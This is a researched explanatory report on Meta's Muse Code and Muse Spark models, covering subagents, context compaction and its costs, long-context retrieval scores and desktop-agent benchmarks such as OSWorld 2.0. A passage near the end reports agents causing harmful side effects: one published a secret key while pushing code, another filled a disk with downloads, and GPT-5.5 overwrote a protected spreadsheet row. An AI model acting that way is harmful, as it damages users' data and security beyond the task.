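Muse Code is a multi-agent coding tool that runs in the terminal. Meta released it in beta four weeks after the recipe and has since announced, in *Your next build starts with Muse*, that it is out of beta.

Muse Code has a main agent and several specialised background agents. According to IT-Online, the background agents stay active for the whole session, so they don't have to gather the same information for every new task, and they choose when to report to the main agent. Hermes, by contrast, had to restart the frontend engineer after the ruling, and the engineer had to read its card again. An agent that stays active avoids this but may rely on its memory of a file that another agent has since changed.

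For larger jobs, the main agent can divide a request among parallel subagents, a feature that PrimeTel's *Meta enters the terminal arena with Muse Code AI agent* calls Agent Fan-out. Each subagent works in an isolated worktree, according to VentureBeat's *Meta enters the AI coding wars with Muse Spark 1.2*. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* defines a worktree as a separate working directory that has its own files and branch but shares the project's history. Two subagents can therefore edit the same file without overwriting each other's work.

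The conflicts can still appear when the agents combine their changes. Suppose one subagent renames "amount" to "amount_cents" in the calculation, while another builds a page that reads "amount". Because the edits are in different files, the version control program Git merges them without a warning, and the page breaks. Running the app's tests after the merge could catch this. Course slides from UT Austin warn that a bad split multiplies token costs and merge conflicts. They advise starting a task only when you can name its output and the point at which it will merge.

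Muse Code keeps a more complete record than the Kanban board. It logs every model call, tool run, approval and edit on the developer's machine, and after a crash it resumes where it stopped (van Weelie, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*). One command turns a task into a plan and waits for the user's approval, and another looks for weaknesses in the plan.

The evidence on results consists mainly of Meta's own benchmark scores:

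| Benchmark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) | 76.2% | 82.9% | 88.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (113 programming tasks) | 53.0% | 59.3% in August, 55.0% in September | 75.4% |
| Meta Internal Coding Bench (440 tasks from Meta's own code) | 68.3% | 70.6% | not given |

Meta ran Muse Spark 1.2 inside Muse Code for the August scores, but those scores don't isolate the effect of the subagents. Meta had also given the model much more training on coding tasks, some of which Muse Spark 1.1 had generated. According to the announcement that Willison quotes, Meta trained the model together with Muse Code, including on the use of subagents. For that reason, van Weelie expects lower scores in other harnesses. Meta doesn't explain on its September page why the DeepSWE score for Muse Spark 1.2 fell by more than four points.

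Meta also published a case study in which Muse Spark 1.2 worked inside Muse Code for up to 24 hours, making more than 1,000 tool calls to speed up programs for graphics chips. The case study is good evidence that Muse Code can sustain a long job, but not that a team did the job better than one agent would have.

Meta says it trained Muse Spark 1.3 "across a diverse set of harnesses", which should make the model less dependent on Muse Code and perhaps better suited to a team like the one in the Hermes recipe. It matched GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench and scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5's 74.0% on DeepSWE.

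## Keeping track of a long session in a million-token context

In Meta's 24-hour case study, Muse Spark 1.2 made more than 1,000 tool calls. If each call adds 1,500 tokens, the session's record exceeds a million-token context window after about 700 calls, and some of it has to be removed.

Meta claims that Muse Spark 1.1 can remember, retrieve and compact its earlier work, but the model can't perform all of these operations alone.

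### Who does what

Suppose a user asks an agent to organise a two-day conference. At step 12, the user mentions that one speaker uses a wheelchair, so every venue has to be step-free. At step 430, the restaurant for the closing dinner cancels, and the agent has to find another. Whether the agent looks for a step-free replacement depends on four operations.

| Operation | What happens to the remark from step 12 | Who does it |
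|---|---|---|
| Retention | It stays in the stored record of the session | The harness or the API |
| Retrieval | It turns up again among hundreds of later messages | The model, or a search tool that the harness provides |
| Truncation | It disappears along with other old messages | The harness or the API |
| Compaction | A shorter record replaces the old messages, and may or may not include it | A model writes the record, and the harness or the API decides when |

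Calling this memory is a little misleading, because the model can use the detail about the wheelchair at step 430 only if the harness or the API includes that part of the record in the request.

A model can't delete anything from its own input. To "actively manage" its context, as Meta puts it, the model would need the harness to provide a tool, such as one that removes an old search result or saves a note to a file. Meta's launch post doesn't mention such a tool, so the claim is probably about the model's skill at finding things in a long input and writing a good summary.

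### Storing the record

Meta's API accepts requests in three formats. With Chat Completions and Messages (the format that Claude Code uses), the harness stores the session record and sends all of it with every request. With the Responses API, Meta's servers can store the record instead. The harness then sends only the new content and the identifier of the previous response, which goes in a field called previous_response_id. In the packing example by de Paola and colleagues, the second request contains the packing list and the identifier, but not the original question about Reykjavik.

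This spares the developer some bookkeeping, but it probably doesn't make the session cheaper, because the model still reads the whole thread and Meta charges the same per token in every format. In *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user calls OpenAI's version of the feature "just a different way to send messages". A harness that keeps the record itself can edit it, for example by cutting a long web page down to the one paragraph about wheelchair access.

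The Chat Completions format doesn't carry the model's reasoning from one step to the next, but the Responses API can return it in encrypted form for the harness to send back later. Without that reasoning, Meta warns, the model "reasons from scratch each turn and can lose the thread".

Suppose that at step 200 the agent ruled out a restaurant because of the stairs at the entrance, but never mentioned this outside its reasoning. If that reasoning is missing at step 430, the restaurant looks like a good choice again. In OpenCode, whether the reasoning carries over depends on a line in the configuration file and on which of two adapters the developer picks. These settings can make the same model in the same harness seem much more forgetful.

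### Making room

The API rejects a request that is too long for the context window, which the input and output share. Meta's sample configuration allows up to 131,072 tokens of output. If a harness reserves that much on every call, 917,504 of the 1,048,576 tokens remain for the input.

The simplest remedy is truncation. Meta's *Chat completion*, a page of its API documentation, describes a sliding window, in which the harness drops the oldest exchanges once the session passes a certain length but always keeps the developer's instructions. The remark about the wheelchair came from the user, so the harness would drop it. The harness could copy such rules into a developer message, which the window preserves and which also outranks the user's messages. If the harness deletes the result of a tool call but leaves the call, the API returns an error.

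Truncation is safer for material that soon goes out of date. Meta ran its desktop tests with screenshot truncation, presumably because the latest screenshot usually matters more than older ones.

Compaction preserves some of the information in what it removes. The agent harness from the software company Docker compacts a session once it fills 90% of the window, according to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has the same default. For Muse Spark 1.1, 90% is about 944,000 tokens, more than the 917,504 above. A harness that reserves room for the full output but waits until 90% of the whole window is full would get an error before it compacted.

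The API can also compact the session. OpenAI lets developers set a threshold beyond which its servers do this and return an encrypted item that carries the important information forward. People can't read the item, so the conference organiser couldn't check whether the step-free rule was still in it. A summary written by a harness is usually plain text, and Inspect also lets developers specify what the summary should concentrate on, such as code snippets. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes some coding tools as better than others at managing context behind the scenes.

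A summary can keep every critical step and still lose the rule behind those steps. At step 300, a reasonable summary might include "booked the Riverside Hotel, which has step-free access". That records what the agent did, but not that every later venue must also have step-free access. When the summary is written, nobody knows that the restaurant will cancel. The next compaction starts from this summary, so the rule stays lost unless the harness has kept the full record and the model can search it.

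### What 500 steps cost

Harnesses often have good reason to compact a session that still fits in the window. Suppose the conference takes 500 steps, and each adds 1,500 tokens of messages, tool results and model output. The final record is 750,000 tokens, which fits. But the first request contains 1,500 tokens, the second 3,000, and so on up to 750,000:

total input = 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 1,500 × 125,250 ≈ 188 million tokens

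At Muse Spark 1.1's full price of $1.25 per million input tokens, the input for all 500 steps costs about $235. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the first 250 steps cost $59 and the last 250 cost $176.

Nearly all of that input is repeated, so most of it could come from the cache at $0.15 per million tokens, a price Meta kept for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta caches repeated prefixes, so the server can reuse its earlier work on everything before the first change. If the cache works every time, the 750,000 new tokens cost $0.94 and the 187 million repeated ones cost $28.07, for a total of about $29.

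Some calls may miss the cache. If one in ten does, the total rises to about $50. Developers can ask Meta to keep the cache for 24 hours, but Meta's servers control how long it lasts. If the user takes several days to approve the menu, the next call could cost 94 cents instead of 11.

Compaction reduces the cost much further. Suppose the harness compacts the session after every 100 steps, leaving a 10,000-token summary. The totals below include the cost of reading the old record and writing each summary, but not the output of the ordinary steps, which is the same with or without compaction.

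| | No caching | Perfect caching |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the full record | $235 | $29 |
| Compact every 100 steps | $53 | $7 |

This session would never reach the default compaction threshold of 90%. That default prevents overflow, but a developer who wants to save money has to set a lower threshold.

At Meta's prices, compacting early seems worthwhile for a long job. Compacting 150,000 tokens into 10,000 costs about 8 cents and saves about 2 cents on each later step, so it pays for itself within about four steps. Because compacting breaks the cache, the user on OpenAI's forum would do it only when the cache has already expired or the session no longer fits. That seems too strict for a long job but makes more sense for a chat that is nearly over.

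A sliding window can be expensive for the same reason. If the harness drops the oldest exchange at every step, everything after the developer's instructions shifts and no longer matches the cache. Sending 150,000 tokens at full price costs 19 cents, while sending all 750,000 from the cache costs 11 cents. The harness should therefore remove old messages in large blocks, many steps apart.

The savings depend on the price. Meta also sells Muse Spark 1.3 at a "contributor" rate, which lets it use the data to improve its products. New input costs $0.10 per million tokens and cached input $0.002, so input for the full 500-step session would cost only about 45 cents with perfect caching. At that rate, saving money is a weak reason to compact. Other reasons are accuracy and speed, since longer inputs take longer to process.

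### Finding one of eight similar texts

MRCR v2 (Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution) tests how accurately a model retrieves something from a long prompt. Meta used OpenAI's version of the data, with prompts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. Each prompt contains eight similar items, such as eight poems about the same animal, and the model might have to write a random code followed by the third poem. It gets no tools, so it can't run a search. This is considerably harder than finding one odd sentence in a long book, because the model has to tell the right poem from seven near-duplicates.

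A program compares the answer with the correct text. With the usual formula for this kind of comparison, the score is:

similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both texts

A perfect copy scores 100%, but a wrong poem can still get a partial score because it will share some characters with the right one. The average is therefore not the share of items that the model found. For example, a model that copied the right poem perfectly half the time and scored 11% the rest of the time would average 55.5%.

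Meta shows Muse Spark 1.1's result only in a chart. For later versions, Meta gives these figures:

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh effort) | 66.3 | 55.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max effort) | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max effort) | 91.5 | 73.8 |

The gain from 1.2 to 1.3 is very large, though some of it may come from the higher reasoning effort. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less exact, because Meta may have used a score reported by OpenAI. It did so for OpenAI's and Google's models in its July report, where it noted that the test setups differed.

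Muse Spark 1.2 was mainly a coding update, so version 1.1 may have scored about the same on this test, but that is a guess. If so, Muse Spark 1.1 could retrieve "information from much earlier work" only some of the time, at least when it had to pick from near-duplicates. It should find a single remark about a wheelchair more easily than the third of eight similar poems.

The scores also support compacting early with the older models. Muse Spark 1.2 scored almost 11 points higher on the shorter prompts than on the longer ones, so a session that fits in the window may still be too long for the model to use reliably. This matters much less for Muse Spark 1.3, which lost less than half a point on the longer prompts.

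### Knowing which rule still applies

MRCR questions specify exactly what the model has to find, but at step 430 of the conference, the model is told only that a restaurant has cancelled. The message doesn't mention wheelchairs, so the model has to realise unprompted that an instruction from step 12 applies to a decision nobody had foreseen.

Instructions also change over a long session. Suppose the user sets a dinner budget of $4,000 at step 30, raises it to $5,000 at step 150, and at step 320 asks the agent to "save $500 on food". A model with perfect retrieval can quote all three messages, but it still has to work out whether the dinner budget is now $4,500 or whether the saving could come from the lunches. If the lunches are an option, it should probably ask the user.

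Meta's figures suggest that retrieval and instruction following can improve at very different rates. From Muse Spark 1.2 to 1.3, the MRCR score for the longest prompts rose by 42.6 points, while the score on Meta's internal index of instruction following by agents rose by 11.6, from 46.2 to 57.8. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on that index, slightly above Muse Spark 1.3, despite its much lower MRCR score. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and the index may include many short tasks, but Muse Spark 1.3 clearly wasn't close to perfect at following instructions despite its near-perfect retrieval.

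Meta says that Muse Spark 1.3 is better than earlier versions at following detailed requirements "without dropping constraints". It also says the model is better at matching a new message to the right task when several are under way in one thread. For instance, if the user writes "make it Thursday", the agent has to determine whether this means the dinner or a speaker's flight.

Meta hasn't published a separate test of Muse Spark 1.1's compaction. It seems to have trained Muse Spark 1.2, the next version, for compaction. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, lists context compaction among the things Meta included when it trained that model together with Muse Code. But we can't tell from a coding score for the two together how much compaction helped.

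Moonshot's BrowseComp results for Kimi K2.5 come closer, since context management alone raised a single agent's score by about 14 points. But that gain may not carry over to a job like the conference, where dozens of rules apply until the end. A BrowseComp question has one short answer, so the agent can forget most of the pages it has read.

A summary can't contain information that the full record lacked, so compaction can help only by making the useful parts easier to find or by leaving room to continue. A tester could measure the trade-off by giving Muse Spark 1.1 the same long jobs with the full record, with truncation and with compaction. Each job would include an early rule that becomes relevant only after the harness has cut or summarised the message containing it. If the agent books a restaurant with stairs in a full-record run, where the remark from step 12 is still in its context,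 a better summary may not solve the problem.

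## Operating a desktop while the task changes

One of Meta's launch demonstrations is similar to the cancelled conference dinner. Muse Spark 1.1 is placing a food order for a dinner party it is organising when new information arrives, and it updates the order without a prompt from the user. Meta presents this as typical of real work, in which "new context arises that changes the task".

Suppose the agent has put eight portions of beef lasagne in the basket on a restaurant's website when a guest writes that she has stopped eating meat. The agent has to look at the message, which is probably in another window, and realise that it affects the basket, then go back, swap one portion for one without meat and check the new total. An agent that only checks whether each click worked will miss the problem, because the order was right until the message came.

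The demonstration is evidence that Muse Spark 1.1 can handle such a change at least once. Meta doesn't say how many attempts it made before recording this one, so estimating the model's success rate requires tests with many tasks.

### Screenshots and clicks

Computer use follows the same loop as other agent work, except that the model observes mainly through screenshots. After each action, such as a click or typing, the harness sends a new screenshot so the model can tell whether the action had the intended effect.

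Every click needs a location. In Meta's desktop tests, the screenshots were 1920 pixels wide and 1080 pixels high, but the model gave locations on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in both directions. The harness has to convert them:

pixel x = grid x ÷ 1000 × 1920

pixel y = grid y ÷ 1000 × 1080

If the model clicks at (500, 250), the mouse goes to pixel (960, 270), halfway across the screen and a quarter of the way down. Grid coordinates mark the same relative position on a screen of any size. On this screen, one unit is about two pixels across and one pixel down, which is precise enough for a button or a checkbox. If a developer forgets to convert the coordinates, the click lands on pixel (500, 250), which makes the model look inaccurate.

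The model can also return several actions at once, such as clicking on the address field, typing the address and pressing Enter. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide to the same kind of loop for OpenAI's models, tells developers to run such a batch in order before taking the next screenshot. Batches save time, but the agent gets no new screenshot until the last action is done. If a window opens after the click, the agent may type the address in the wrong place.

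In a working example for developers, De Paola and colleagues give Muse Spark 1.1 a Linux desktop in a throwaway sandbox, with a single instruction to find the Minesweeper game, open it and play. The model gets no coordinates or list of clicks. Unlike the dinner party example, this one requires it to find a program without being told where it is. The game is an easier setting, though, because the board changes only when the player clicks. De Paola and colleagues don't report how often the model won.

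In another of Meta's demonstrations, Muse Spark 1.1 extracts useful photos from a smartphone video, reasons about the product, and creates a Facebook Marketplace listing in the user's browser. Some of the details it needs are only in the video, so it has to retain them while it fills in the form. If the video shows a scratch on a table leg, for instance, the listing should mention it. Mistakes matter more here than in a sandbox because the listing goes out under the user's name, which is one reason for an agent to confirm risky actions first.

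### Long jobs in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, announced OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. The benchmark contains 108 tasks on a Linux desktop with office, creative and scientific software. The lab also built 31 websites for it, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so that it could control their content.

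The benchmark paper, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), reports that a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per job. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls, compared with about 30 for agents on the original OSWorld. The 318 figure is one model's average, although Meta's evaluation report gives it next to the human time as if both described people.

In one job, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, collects receipts from an email account and charges from the bank, and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email can arrive that changes the claim. In another job, which involves purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a different request, and a later correction changes the budget and the vendor rules again.

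XLANG Lab compared two frontier models on the purchase orders, and both failed. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that had come in for one of the purchases.

Only 10 of the 108 jobs include this kind of change. At most six others test whether the agent asks a simulated user for missing information, and another six have a screen that keeps moving. In a hotel booking, for example, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. Agents can find its close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time they click. Muse Spark 1.1 generates 119 tokens per second, so 600 tokens of reasoning before a click take about five seconds.

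On the 10 jobs that change while the model is working, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each earned 45% to 46% of the available credit, slightly less than on the whole benchmark. Meta's report doesn't give Muse Spark 1.1's score on these jobs. That score would be only weak evidence, since a single job could change it by up to 10 percentage points.

In Meta's runs, the model's only tool was one for controlling the screen, mouse and keyboard, and each attempt was limited to 500 steps. This limit is generous because one step can contain a batch of actions. When XLANG Lab tested Claude Opus 4.8 with batches, it averaged 482 tool calls in 103 steps. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the jobs whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so its failures weren't due to a lack of steps.

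A program grades each job by inspecting the final state of the computer at an average of 27 checkpoints. For the expense claim, these might include the amount, the account code and the attachments. The agent can use any method to reach the result. A language model uses a checklist to grade the few things that code can't judge, such as whether an email suits its purpose. Those judgements make up 11.53% of the total score.

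Each model gets a partial score, which is the average share of credit it earned per job, and a binary score, which is the share of jobs in which it passed every checkpoint. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, charts the binary score and notes that it is low even for frontier models, because the agent has to finish the entire job.

### Who scored what

Meta shows Muse Spark 1.1's two scores in a chart. The *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) from Yutori, which sells a competing agent, lists a partial score of 47.3% for the model. The settings match Meta's, so this is presumably Meta's own result. Two other lists are useful for later models. Snorkel AI, a data company and partner in the benchmark that has run some of the tests, publishes one, titled *OSWorld 2.0*. The other is from Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks and records who produced each result and how.

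| Model | Partial | Fully correct | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 47.3% | in a chart only | presumably Meta, listed by Yutori |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | XLANG Lab |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% | not given | reported by Alibaba, listed by Yutori |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 47.6% | 17.9% | Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
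| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not given | Google, listed by Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | OpenAI, listed by Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, listed by Steel.dev |

Muse Spark 1.1 scored a little below GPT-5.5 on partial credit, clearly below Claude Opus 4.8 and far above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of fully correct jobs matters more to users. Other models with partial scores between 47% and 50% got 13% to 19% of the jobs fully right, so Muse Spark 1.1 probably did too.

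Muse Spark 1.2 gained only 0.3 points of partial credit, which is less than one job is worth and unsurprising for an update that focused on coding. Muse Spark 1.3 gained much more, though some of that may come from Meta's use of higher reasoning effort or from changes to the benchmark.

Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 have different tasks and grading. OpenAI's and Google's scores in the table come from an offline subset of the August release, and Google's is the best of three runs. Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for Claude Fable 5.1.

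The setup can change a score a lot. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort, once with 31.4% of jobs fully correct and once with 44.3%. It also lists Muse Spark 1.2 at 15.8%, below Meta's figure, and Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.3%, well above it. A gap of a few points between two models in the table is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Muse Spark 1.3 is almost certainly better at these jobs than 1.1, but it isn't clear whether it is better than Claude Opus 5.

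### How small errors add up

A simple model explains part of the gap between partial credit and finished work. Suppose a job takes 318 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time regardless of what happened before, and the agent never repairs an error. The chance of getting through the whole job without one is:

0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.041, or about 4%

The average run has only about three errors. If these cause the agent to miss three of 27 checkpoints, it earns 89% of the credit, but the job still counts as a failure.

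Now suppose the agent notices and repairs half of its errors. The chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the share of runs that end without one rises to 0.995³¹⁸, or about 20%. Better repair raises it much further (ignoring the extra steps that the repairs take):

| Share of errors repaired | Runs that end without an error |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 53% |
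| 90% | 73% |

Repairing nine out of ten errors helps as much as making a tenth as many, and it may be easier. An agent that types an amount into the expense form can check the field in the next screenshot, then compare the whole form with the guidelines before submitting it. Correcting the same error after submission might require a new claim.

Each model that XLANG Lab analysed spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from errors and repairing them. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. Most of the jobs ended with errors in them, so it isn't plausible that there was little to repair. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and carried on with its plan regardless. Muse Spark 1.1 wasn't part of this analysis, so it may be better or worse at repair.

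The simple model also gets something wrong. It predicts that most failed jobs are nearly right, but they aren't. Claude Opus 4.8 earned full credit on 20.6% of the jobs, so to reach 54.8% overall, it must have averaged only 43% on the rest:

(54.8 − 20.6) ÷ (1 − 0.206) ≈ 43

For Muse Spark 1.2, the same calculation gives 36%. The likely reason is that errors aren't independent. If an agent misses the chat message about the new budget, it fills in every later purchase order under the old rule. Each click works and each form looks fine, but half of the job is wrong. Reading back a field won't reveal this error, so the agent has to check the chat again before it finishes.

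The length of a job matters roughly as the model predicts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Agents also did poorly on many short jobs, earning less than 30% of the credit on 44% of those that take people less than half an hour. These include jobs in which a person closes a moving pop-up without thinking, or sees at a glance that an edited video looks wrong.

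### Shorter tasks

Meta also tested Muse Spark 1.1 on OSWorld-Verified, which XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* presented in July 2025 as a revision of OSWorld. The original has 369 tasks, and Meta used the 361 that don't depend on Google Drive. People need a median of about two minutes per task in the original set. Meta again gave the model only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and limited it to 200 steps and one attempt per task.

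The OSWorld team's list of verified scores, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces, provides a more independent result for this benchmark. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 80.7% in a single run limited to 100 steps, half as many as Meta allowed. Among models without extra tools, only Claude Fable 5 (86.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (83.4%) had scored higher by early August. Both came out around the time of Muse Spark 1.1 or later, so this was a very good result for July.

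An agent can complete 80.7% of short tasks and still fail most long ones. If a short task takes 30 steps, that completion rate implies that each step succeeds about 99.3% of the time. At the same reliability, a 318-step run would be error-free only 10% of the time. Epoch AI writes in its review of the original benchmark that near-perfect scores would mean a model can carry out "simple, realistic tasks".

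Scores on short tasks are a poor guide to scores on long ones. MiniMax M3 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, by 75.2% to 72.1%, but earned 22.3% of the credit on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 41.5%. Muse Spark 1.1 led MiniMax M3 by 5.5 points on the short tasks and earned more than twice as much credit on the long ones. This somewhat supports Meta's claim that the model keeps track through extended sessions, at least compared with other models of the time.

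WebArena-Verified, the third benchmark, runs entirely in a web browser. Its 812 tasks use six websites hosted by the tester, including a shop, a forum and a site where programmers work together. The benchmark's makers rechecked every task and success criterion by hand, and a program checks the agent's answer or the final state of the site. Meta allowed up to 150 tool calls per task and shows the score only in a chart.

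The agent also gets more help in this test, because it receives both screenshots and the page's DOM, a structured description of the elements on the page. To add lasagne to a basket, it can look up the button by name instead of finding it in a screenshot. Many real websites offer the same information, so the help is fair, but a good score wouldn't show how well the model copes with an unfamiliar desktop program. Meta's description of the test also doesn't mention messages that arrive during a task.

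### "Minimal human intervention"

Meta's phrase refers to navigating unfamiliar interfaces, and in that narrow sense it may well be accurate. XLANG Lab found that agents usually fail on OSWorld 2.0 because they lose track of requirements, miss new information, guess when they should ask, or don't check their work, and rarely because they can't operate a program. The Minesweeper recipe and the 80.7% score on short tasks also suggest that Muse Spark 1.1 can usually find the right button by itself.

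The scores don't support the idea that the model finishes long jobs with little help, though a reader could easily take the phrase that way. If it gets about 16 out of 100 expense claims fully right, the user still has to check all 100, because they don't know in advance which ones are right.

The agent could still be worth using. Suppose a claim takes 96 minutes by hand, checking the agent's version takes 20 minutes, and fixing a bad one takes another 50. The user then spends an average of 20 + 0.84 × 50 = 62 minutes per claim, about a third less than by hand. With Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta says gets 32% of the jobs right, the average falls only to 54 minutes. Twice as many jobs are correct, but the user still has to check them all. Under these assumptions, a faster way to check the work would save more time than the better model does.

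XLANG Lab spent about $72 per job on Claude Opus 4.8 and $26 on GPT-5.5. Including the attempts that weren't fully correct, each fully correct job cost roughly $350 with Opus 4.8 and $200 with GPT-5.5. Snorkel AI lists no costs for the Muse Spark models.

An agent can get a perfect score and still leave the user with problems to fix, because XLANG Lab reports harmful side effects separately. In one case, an agent pushed a project to a code-sharing site as instructed and published a secret key along with it. In another, an agent saw that the computer had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, which filled the disk.

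Muse Spark 1.1 is therefore better suited to jobs whose results a person can check quickly, such as a dinner order. The host can read the basket in half a minute before paying, and will probably notice if it still includes beef for the vegetarian guest.

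## Choosing between a script, a tool call and a mouse click

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename 40 photos by date, so that IMG_2041.jpg becomes 2026-05-03_01.jpg. The agent could click on each photo in the file manager and type the new name, or write a short script that renames all 40. If the photos are in an online album, the album's MCP server might offer a tool for renaming them.

Meta says it trained Muse Spark 1.1 to write scripts "when automation is faster", to click "when direct interaction is simpler", and to generate batches of actions at each step. The agent has to judge which approach is faster or simpler before it knows whether its script will work.

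### When a script is worth writing

Renaming a photo by hand takes three steps: selecting it, typing the new name and pressing Enter. Suppose a script takes 12 steps to write and test, however many photos there are. Both methods then take 12 steps for four photos, and the script takes fewer for five or more. For 40 photos, the script takes 12 steps instead of 120.

This comparison leaves out checking the results. An agent that clicks can see each new name in the next screenshot, but one that runs a script has to check the names separately. If checking takes six steps, the script takes 18 steps in total, which is fewer than clicking only when there are at least seven photos.

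The script may also fail. If it works with probability p, and the agent otherwise renames all n photos by hand, then:

expected steps with a script = 18 + (1 − p) × 3n

This is less than 3n when n is greater than 6 ÷ p. If a script works half the time, trying it first therefore saves steps on average when there are 13 or more photos. With 40 photos, it saves steps on average if the script works more than 15% of the time.

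The formula assumes that a failed script leaves the photos unchanged, which may not be true. Suppose the script names each photo by the date on which the user copied it to the computer, and doesn't add a number. All 40 photos get the same name. On Linux, the usual command for renaming a file normally replaces any existing file with that name without a warning, so each photo overwrites the one before and only the last is left. A file manager would normally have shown a warning at the second photo. Testing the script on a single photo wouldn't have revealed the problem. The agent should work on a copy of the folder or have the script print the new names before it changes anything, either of which adds only a step or two.

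*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) makes the general point that commands give clearer feedback than screenshots, including a code that indicates success or failure, but have larger effects that are harder to reverse. *ClawGUI* (2026) adds that users can't watch command-line work or step in. A user watching the file manager could stop the agent when the first wrong date appeared.

Clicking can also go wrong, but each error tends to affect only one photo. If 1% of steps go wrong, 120 steps produce about one error. A script is more likely to get every photo right or every photo wrong, though a mistake in all 40 names is easier to notice than a mistake in one.

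If the online album has a website but no way for programs to connect to it, the agent may have to click through all 40 photos.

### Sending several actions at once

Batching makes clicking faster. If each of 40 photos needs three actions and the agent calls the model before every action, the job takes 120 calls, or ten minutes at about five seconds of reasoning per call. Sending the three actions for each photo together reduces this to 40 calls and a little over three minutes.

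The agent could send all 120 actions in one batch. But if the second photo's new name already exists, a warning appears after the sixth action, and the other 114 go to the wrong window. With one photo per batch, the agent sees the warning before it starts on the third photo.

A batch should therefore end where the next action depends on something the agent hasn't seen yet. In an example from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), a computer-use model that combines commands with clicks filled in an email with 21 actions in a row, then stopped when the attachment window opened. The model's batches averaged 3.1 actions. On OSWorld 2.0, the models that batched averaged 95 to 136 steps per job, compared with 174 to 327 for those that took one action at a time. These were different models, so batching may not explain the whole gap.

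The software that carries out the actions can make long batches safer. The interface in *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each target immediately before acting on it. A batch can include a step that waits for an event, such as a dialog opening. If an action fails or the wait takes too long, the interface stops the batch and reports where it stopped. With such checks, the 120-action batch could have stopped at the warning. Meta doesn't mention such checks in its description of the OSWorld runs.

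### The missing test

Meta's OSWorld evaluation didn't fully test how the model chooses between scripting and clicking, because the model had no direct access to a shell. It may have been able to open a terminal with the mouse and type a script there, but Meta doesn't report whether it did.

Three other tests in Meta's evaluation report don't let the model choose between a script and a click for the same desktop job. Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line but no desktop. GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents and spreadsheets for 220 professional tasks, provides a shell and web browsing but no control of a desktop. WebArena-Verified takes place in a browser.

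No outside test appears to measure how well Muse Spark 1.1 chooses between these methods. *WeaveBench* (2026) comes close in design, but it came out in June, before the model's release. Each of its tasks spans several applications and requires both graphical work and commands or code, so it tests how well agents combine methods more than how well they choose between them. Wang and colleagues gave six models a free choice of methods, but none was a version of Muse Spark. They list Muse Spark 1.3 only for comparison, with Meta's own score.

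A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A tester could give Muse Spark 1.1 a shell and a mouse, ask it to rename 1, 5, 10 and 40 photos, and record when it switches to a script. The tester could then make it repeat each job with the other method to see whether its original choice was faster.

### Agents that can both code and click

*OpenComputer* (2026) provides some evidence from another model on how much the choice matters. On 343 desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% through the screen, averaging 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% with commands and scripts, averaging 141 seconds. Per completed task, that is about 14 minutes through the screen and three and a half with code. A user who can't easily check the result might still prefer the screen, which was somewhat more reliable.

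The advantage shifts to command-line agents when the tasks suit commands. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tests agents on 45 phone tasks chosen on that basis, such as editing many items or filtering by several conditions. Every command-line agent beat every graphical one, with about half as many steps, though the best completed only 68.9% of the tasks.

In *CoAct-1*, Song, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent does better when it can both write code and click. A main agent gives each part of a task either to a programmer agent or to one that clicks. They ran the system on the original OSWorld tasks with each of those two agents alone, then with both.

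| Available methods | Tasks completed | Average steps |
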